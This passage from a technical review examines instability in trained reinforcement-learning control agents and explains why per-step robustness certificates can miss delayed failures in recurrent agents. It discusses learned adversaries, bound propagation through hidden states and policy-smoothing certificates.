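| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 | higher |
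| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 | higher |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 | similar |

Only Pointmass became stable. Walker Stand improved most among the others, with its exponent falling by 61 percent. In Walker Walk, the exponent fell by 13 percent, so a gap takes only about nine more steps to grow from 10⁻⁴ to 1. In Cartpole Swingup, the exponent rose by more than half.

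The exponents also predict performance under noise poorly. Cartpole Swingup became less stable by this measure but scored higher under noise, while Walker Stand became much more stable and scored about the same. The penalty may help against noise in another way, perhaps by discouraging actions with uncertain results. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since each task had three trained agents and these exponents have no error ranges.

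### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) offers a second remedy, which works with any training method. Young and Pugeault record 128 episodes of a trained agent and keep the best one as a reference. They then continue training with a new reward, 1 / (1 + (κd)²), where κ is a constant and d is the distance between the agent's next observation and the observation that follows the nearest point in the reference. The agent maximizes this reward by reaching the reference trajectory and following it at the same pace.

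They tested this on SAC and PPO, again using policies that act only on the current observation. The table gives the largest exponent before and after the extra training.

| Task | SAC before | SAC after | PPO before | PPO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker Walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
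| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

The largest value, 0.2058, belongs to an agent without memory and is higher than any of DreamerV3's. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different simulator versions and computed exponents differently. Even so, rapid growth probably doesn't require a recurrent state.

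After the extra training, SAC's exponents fell by about a factor of ten. PPO's fell much less, and its exponent in Walker Walk rose slightly, although Young and Pugeault report a reduction of about a factor of ten for both methods. PPO's low exponents on the Humanoid tasks do not indicate good control, because it never learned those tasks and scored below 100 out of 1,000. SAC scored about 920 in Humanoid Walk before the extra training and 940 after it. In one pair of runs from the same position, the original SAC agent fell over and the retrained one stayed upright, so the instability did lead to a failure in this case.

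They blame the original reward, which in Humanoid Walk depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the agent isn't directly rewarded for correcting a disturbance in anything else. This can't be the whole explanation, since SAC and PPO were trained with the same reward in Walker Stand but SAC's exponent was about five times as high.

None of the exponents fell below zero. If an agent can't observe how far it has travelled, it can't correct a small shift in that distance, so the shift never fades. The values just above zero may therefore be close to the best possible.

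A large exponent can be desirable. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (Nasir and Zenati, 2025) maps exponents across the starting positions of memoryless navigation agents. Nasir and Zenati want high values beside obstacles, where nearby paths should separate because the agent steers away. To find places where an agent gets stuck, they simulated many runs and recorded where each ended. Their method revealed serious flaws in agents that seemed successful when judged by reward alone.

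### Why the settling GRU policies differ

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the contrast with Li and colleagues' results. Each return to the start of the maze erases any physical difference between two runs, so only a difference in memory remains. A walking robot is not reset during its 1,000 steps, so physical differences can persist. A tiny change in the maze agent's memory also seldom changes its move, whereas almost any change in a walking robot's state alters its continuous motor commands.

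The measurements differ too. Li and colleagues tracked the combined state of memory and environment after their agents had settled into a routine, while Young and Pugeault tracked only the physical state, from the start of an episode.

Both calculations cover 1,000 steps, but Li and colleagues describe letting the gap between runs evolve without shrinking it back to its starting size. If the gap started at 10⁻⁴ and could not exceed 1, the exponent could be at most about 0.009, however quickly the runs separated. The signs of the two sets of exponents are therefore easier to compare than their sizes.

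Li and colleagues suggest that recurrent agents may behave chaotically in continuous control, but they did not test this. Legged movement alone is not enough to show that an agent behaves chaotically, because the LSTM-controlled robot that Rush and colleagues disturbed largely recovered.

The test proposed earlier for Bossfight and Bigfish could also show which part of the system amplifies disturbances here. It would replay the same recorded observations to two slightly different copies of DreamerV3's memory. Both copies would also need the same actions and random numbers. If the copies converged while the live robots still diverged, the growth would depend on the feedback loop through the robot's body.

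## Why step-by-step robustness tests miss delayed failures

Most robustness guarantees for reinforcement-learning agents cover one decision at a time. They rely on a per-step test, which checks whether any allowed change to the current observation could alter the current action. If an agent without memory passes this test at every step of an episode, the perturbations cannot affect the episode. But a recurrent agent can pass at every step and still fail because of a single false observation.

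### What a per-step test certifies

For a recurrent agent with memory h_{t−1} and observation x_t, a per-step certificate is a number b such that

D(π(· | h_{t−1}, x_t), π(· | h_{t−1}, x′)) ≤ b for every x′ within ε of x_t.

Here π(· | h, x) is the agent's probability distribution over actions, and D is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. D compares two distributions with the same memory. If the agent always takes its highest-scoring action, D is either 0 or 1, so the test measures only whether the action changes.

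Zhang and colleagues computed certificates of this kind for DQN agents in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It is impossible to test every altered image, so they bounded each nonlinear part of the network above and below with simpler functions. They used these bounds to calculate how far any other action's score could rise above the preferred action's score. If no other action's score can exceed the preferred action's, no allowed perturbation changes the agent's choice.

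They also used these calculations in training, to penalise agents whose choices a perturbation could change. With ε = 1/255, the resulting agents had certificates for all of their actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 percent in BankHeist and 47.5 percent in RoadRunner. An ordinary DQN agent had none. But an agent without certificates can still do well under attack. A Pong agent they trained with PGD instead kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, although the method could certify none of its actions.

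For an agent without memory, certificates for single actions extend by induction to the whole episode. The clean and perturbed runs start in the same state. If the first action is the same in both, the environment moves to the same next state, where the next certificate applies, and so on to the end. Zhang and colleagues could therefore guarantee the Pong agent's score from a given starting condition. When some steps lack a certificate, the tester has to follow every action the agent might take at those steps. Twenty such steps with three possible actions each would require about 3.5 billion runs.

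### The bound on lost return

The same paper gives a bound that still holds when some actions change. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s without an attacker, and Ṽ(s) the expected return when the worst possible attacker may falsify every observation. Then

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

α = 2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] R_max

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The maximum runs over all states s and all false states ŝ that the attacker may show in their place. If no perturbation can change the agent's action probabilities much, the agent can't lose much return.

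At γ = 0.99, the constant α is about 19,800 times R_max, while the most any agent could lose is 200 times R_max. The bound is therefore informative only if D stays below about 0.01 everywhere. Its main practical use was to justify the training penalty, which keeps D small.

Both the induction and the bound assume that the policy depends only on the current observation. In a recurrent agent, a perturbed observation x_t can change the memory h_t even if it does not change the action a_t. The environment then moves to the same next state, but the next certificate no longer applies, because the tester computed it for the unperturbed memory.

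One could repair the bound by treating the agent's whole history of observations as the state. The attacker would then replace one history with another, and D would have to be small for every false history the attacker could build up. This requirement is much stronger than what a per-step test checks. For agents with a frame stack, a per-step test is enough if it perturbs every frame in the stack, because their entire memory is in the current input.

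### A corridor that passes every test

Suppose an agent receives a cue of +0.1 or −0.1 at step 0 and stores it. The agent then moves through a 50-step corridor, keeping 99 percent of the stored value at each step and ignoring what it observes. At the junction, it turns right if the stored value is positive and left if it is negative. The reward is on the side the cue indicated.

With ε = 0.15, an attacker can turn a cue of +0.1 into −0.05. All later observations are accurate.

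| Step | Clean memory | Perturbed memory | Clean action | Perturbed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cue) | 0.1 | −0.05 | forward | forward |
| 25 | 0.0778 | −0.0389 | forward | forward |
| 50 | 0.0605 | −0.0303 | forward | forward |
| 51 (junction) | 0.0605 | −0.0303 | right | left |

The agent turns the wrong way, yet it passes the per-step test at all 52 steps. At the cue, it goes forward whatever it observes. In the corridor and at the junction, the current observation can't alter the memory or the action. The largest one-step change in the action distribution is therefore zero. The bound on lost return would then also be zero, but the agent loses its entire reward.

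A test for contraction would also miss the problem. The gap between the two memories shrinks at every step, from 0.15 to 0.091, but they still have opposite signs, and the sign would be wrong even if they faded much faster.

Better training could not make this agent safe, because the attacker can make the two cues look the same. An observed value of 0 could come from either +0.1 or −0.1, and the agent sees the cue only once. If the agent instead averaged three readings and the attacker could alter only one, the average would keep the correct sign, with a magnitude of at least 0.05, and the agent would turn the right way. The per-step test gives the same perfect result whether the agent uses one reading or three.

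### Four causes of the blind spot

The test misses the failure partly because it starts from clean memory. At the junction, it uses the stored value 0.0605 and varies only the current observation. A tester who started from −0.0303 would notice the wrong turn immediately, but would first have to work out which false memory values an attacker can create.

The test also scores only the immediate action. At the cue, the perturbation moves the memory by 0.15, and the score leaves this out.

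Letting the episode run to its end and recording the return would fix the scoring, but the result would still depend on how the attacker chose the perturbation. Many attacks, such as Zhang and colleagues' maximal action difference attack, maximise the immediate change in the action distribution. In the corridor, every altered cue scores zero on this measure, so the attacker has no reason to prefer −0.05 to any other value. Their Robust Sarsa attack estimates how much reward will follow each action, but it also works by changing the current action, so it too would find no useful perturbation at the cue.

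Finally, an average can hide a rare late failure. Suppose an agent earns one point per step for 1,000 steps, and in 2 percent of episodes an early false observation makes it lose the last 50 points. Its average falls by one point, or 0.1 percent. A tester who runs 50 episodes has a 36 percent chance of never seeing the failure. Discounting makes the failure even harder to detect, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 500 steps away has less than 1 percent of its undiscounted weight.

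### Paired runs at every delay

The most direct remedy is to repeat the paired-run experiment for every delay. The experimenter picks a critical moment, such as the junction, and alters one observation k steps before it, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each k yields three measurements: when the actions first differ, how far apart the two runs' memories are at the critical moment, and how often the agent fails. *ARB4WM* also varies the timing of its attacks, but it alters many frames in each episode.

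A sweep can miss the failure if it skips steps or uses the wrong perturbation. Only one of the corridor's 52 steps is vulnerable, so testing every tenth step could easily miss it. Random noise drawn uniformly from −0.15 to 0.15 flips the sign of a positive cue in only one draw in six. A tester who picks both the step and the noise at random would find the failure about once in 310 runs, and would need about 930 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once.

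Real images have thousands of pixels, so random noise is much less likely to produce a harmful combination. The tester would need to search for a perturbation that changes a later action, as proposed for the time-bomb attack. Even then, the test can't prove that there are no failures.

### Attackers trained on the whole episode

An attacker can also learn from the final outcome. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) held the victim fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a second network to perturb the victim's observations. Like the antagonist that Sun and colleagues trained, this adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward, but it designs the perturbations itself and may alter every observation. Training it requires no access to the victim's weights.

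This objective covers delayed failures. In the corridor, an adversary would earn more whenever it happened to push the cue below zero, even though the benefit came 51 steps later. The method's theory assumes a victim without memory, but it extends to recurrent victims if their hidden state is treated as part of the environment's state. The adversary doesn't observe that hidden state, so it also used an LSTM when attacking LSTM victims.

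The researchers attacked simulated robots in MuJoCo. They trained 100 to 200 adversaries against each victim and reported results for the most damaging one. The table compares this learned attack with one that maximises the immediate change in action. Scores are averages over 50 episodes.

| Task | Victim | No attack | Immediate-change attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | No memory | 3,167 | 1,410 | 636 |
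| Hopper | LSTM | 3,060 | 2,397 | 784 |
| Walker2d | No memory | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | LSTM | 2,785 | 2,471 | 1,523 |
| Ant | No memory | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 |
| Ant | LSTM | 5,696 | 3,800 | −513 |
| HalfCheetah | No memory | 7,117 | 1,836 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah | LSTM | 5,609 | 4,768 | −886 |

The immediate-change attack makes the LSTM agents look much safer than they are. It lowered their scores by 11 to 33 percent, compared with 36 to 74 percent for the agents without memory. Under the learned attack, the LSTM agents lost most of their advantage, and in HalfCheetah the LSTM agent did worse than the one without memory. Some scores were negative because the robots moved backwards.

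A one-step attack that didn't account for damage building up in memory would produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that this is the cause. The adversary perturbed every step, and its advantage was also large against victims without memory, where all of it must have come through the environment. An LSTM may also react less to its latest observation, which would weaken a one-step attack without causing delayed failures.

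A test of single false observations would have to let the adversary alter only one step per episode and then let the episode continue, but this limit makes the adversary harder to train. A learned attack may also miss the worst case. In Walker2d, for example, Robust Sarsa reduced the LSTM agent's score to 1,259, lower than any of the learned adversaries did.

Memory can also help an agent defend itself. In a small grid world, an adversary shifted the agent's observed position by one square. A policy without memory repeatedly ran into traps, while a policy with eight internal memory states almost eliminated the adversary's effect. An agent that remembers where it was can recognise an implausible reported position.

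The LSTM agents had to learn this kind of defence. Zhang and colleagues trained the LSTM agent for Ant alongside an adversary, which raised its worst score from −513 to 716. Adding a penalty on large changes in action raised it to 3,765. In HalfCheetah, the corresponding scores were −886, 2,485 and 4,806. Limiting one-step changes evidently helps in practice, though it doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave later.

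### Bounds carried through the hidden state

To prove that no delayed failure exists, a tester has to track every memory that a perturbation could produce. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that can do this for standard recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, and applies it to classifiers, which read a whole sequence and then give one answer.

The method first computes a range for the input to each nonlinear function, such as a gate. Within that range, it encloses the function between an upper and a lower line. An LSTM also multiplies gates by stored values, and the method encloses those products between linear functions too. It then works backwards from the output, substituting one step's bounds into the next, until the output depends only on the observations. The result has the form

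output ≤ output bound without perturbation + Σ_k ε_k ‖Λ_k W_x‖

where ε_k is the perturbation allowed at step k, W_x holds the weights applied to each observation, and Λ_k collects the weights and slopes between step k and the output. The sum gives each observation its own share of the possible error. For one false frame, only one ε_k is above zero, although the slopes at later steps still have to allow for the uncertain memory.

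A tester could combine this with the induction for agents without memory by recording a clean run, allowing a perturbation at step t, and computing the range of possible memories at each later step. As long as every memory in the range leads to the recorded action, the environment evolves as it did in the clean run, so the recorded observations remain valid. If this holds until the end, the tester has certified the episode.

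In the corridor with ε = 0.15, a cue of +0.1 gives a memory value between −0.05 and 0.25. By the junction, the range is −0.030 to 0.151, which includes both signs, so the method correctly does not certify the agent. With ε = 0.09, the range at the junction is 0.006 to 0.115, which is entirely positive, so the agent is safe.

The corridor is easy because its memory follows a linear rule. In a real LSTM or GRU, the computed range is wider than the true one, and the excess can accumulate. A simple model shows how. The gap between a smooth curve and the lines around it grows with the square of the range's width w, so one step might change the width to

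w′ = a w + κ w²

where a is the share of the disturbance that the memory really keeps and κ reflects how curved the gates are. Take κ = 0.5 and a starting width of 0.1. With a = 0.9, the computed range keeps shrinking. With a = 0.99, it grows, and after 25 steps it exceeds 2, the full range of a GRU unit. The true disturbance has by then shrunk to 0.078. The calculation is useless at that point, even though the network is stable.

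In this model, the range shrinks only if it starts below (1 − a)/κ, which is 0.2 for a = 0.9 and 0.02 for a = 0.99. Certificates would therefore be hardest to obtain for agents with long memories, which are also the most exposed to delayed failures. These figures are illustrative, and the actual rate depends on the network and the method.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) used enclosing functions to train agents without memory but not LSTM agents, because they considered the calculation too computationally demanding. *POPQORN* also has no model of an environment, so if an agent's action could change, the tester must work out which new observations might follow. With continuous actions, this problem arises almost immediately.

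### Certificates for the whole episode

Instead of tracking the agent's memory, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the agent receives it. The noise partly masks the attacker's perturbation, because the same noisy observation could often have come from a clean one.

Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p under this noise and without an attacker. "Success" can mean anything that the tester can judge from the whole episode, such as a total reward above some threshold. Kumar and colleagues prove that under attack

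P(success) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The budget B limits the perturbations of the entire episode together: it is the square root of the sum of all their squared entries. With p = 0.99, the guaranteed success rate is 91 percent for B = σ and 63 percent for B = 2σ.

The guarantee covers agents with memory, including LSTMs, because the proof makes no assumption about the policy and treats the agent and environment as one system whose next step may depend on everything that has happened so far. However, Kumar and colleagues did not test a recurrent agent. They tested DQN and DDPG agents that used either a single frame or a stack of frames. They perturbed each frame once, when it first arrived, and left the same error in place while the frame remained in the stack.

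The corridor is the worst case the theorem allows. In the proof, the most damaging attacker uses its whole budget on one number in the first observation, and success depends on whether that number passes a threshold. If the corridor agent adds noise with σ = 0.1 to the cue, it turns the right way 84 percent of the time without an attack. For a budget of B = 0.15, the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 31 percent, and the attacker can reduce it to exactly that by changing the cue from +0.1 to −0.05.

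The theorem has to cover such cases, so its guarantee doesn't improve when an agent recovers. An agent that forgets a false frame in five steps gets the same guarantee as one that never forgets it, if p, B and σ are the same. A tighter guarantee would need an extra assumption, for example that the memory contracts and that its remaining error is too small to change an action.

The certificates were useful on short tasks. For Cartpole and a single round of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, the smoothed agent's guaranteed performance was higher than an undefended agent's performance under an actual attack. For full games of Pong, Kumar and colleagues found that the certificates did not scale with the length of the game.

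With image inputs, small changes to each pixel also add up quickly. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 1/255 gives B = 0.33. For a strong guarantee, σ would have to be at least as large, which means adding noise of about a third of the full brightness range to every frame. Altering a single frame gives the same B regardless of episode length, but altering 100 frames by the same amount makes B ten times as large.

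Certificates of this type can also cover rare failures, because a tester can apply the theorem to many reward thresholds and bound the whole distribution of returns, including the share of very bad episodes. Kumar and colleagues used these bounds to calculate a guaranteed average return. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses optimisation to bound the average directly, for policies that act on the current state.

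Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended that method to a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes:

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)], with β below zero

where R is the return of an episode. How well this reveals rare failures depends on β. If an agent earns 1 in 98 percent of episodes and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.98. The risk-averse measure gives 0.973 at β = −0.6 and 0.39 at β = −10. The lowest value that Li and colleagues used for evaluation was −0.6, so on returns of this size their measure would barely register the failures.

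Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, which matches the case of a single false frame. Their calculation compares the probability of each possible episode with and without the perturbation. Given what the agent received at the first step, the later steps have the same probabilities in both cases, so their terms cancel. The terms should also cancel for an agent with memory, because its memory depends only on what it received. But Li and colleagues define the policy as a function of the current observation and don't extend the calculation to agents with memory.

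Moderately risk-averse training usually raised the guaranteed performance, especially for larger perturbations, while too much risk aversion lowered it. In a machine-maintenance task, risk-averse agents repaired the machine earlier, so a false reading was less likely to change their decision. This safety margin works because the current reading shows roughly how worn the machine is. The other two tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, also let the agent act on its current observation, so none of the tasks tested whether an agent can protect information it has to remember.
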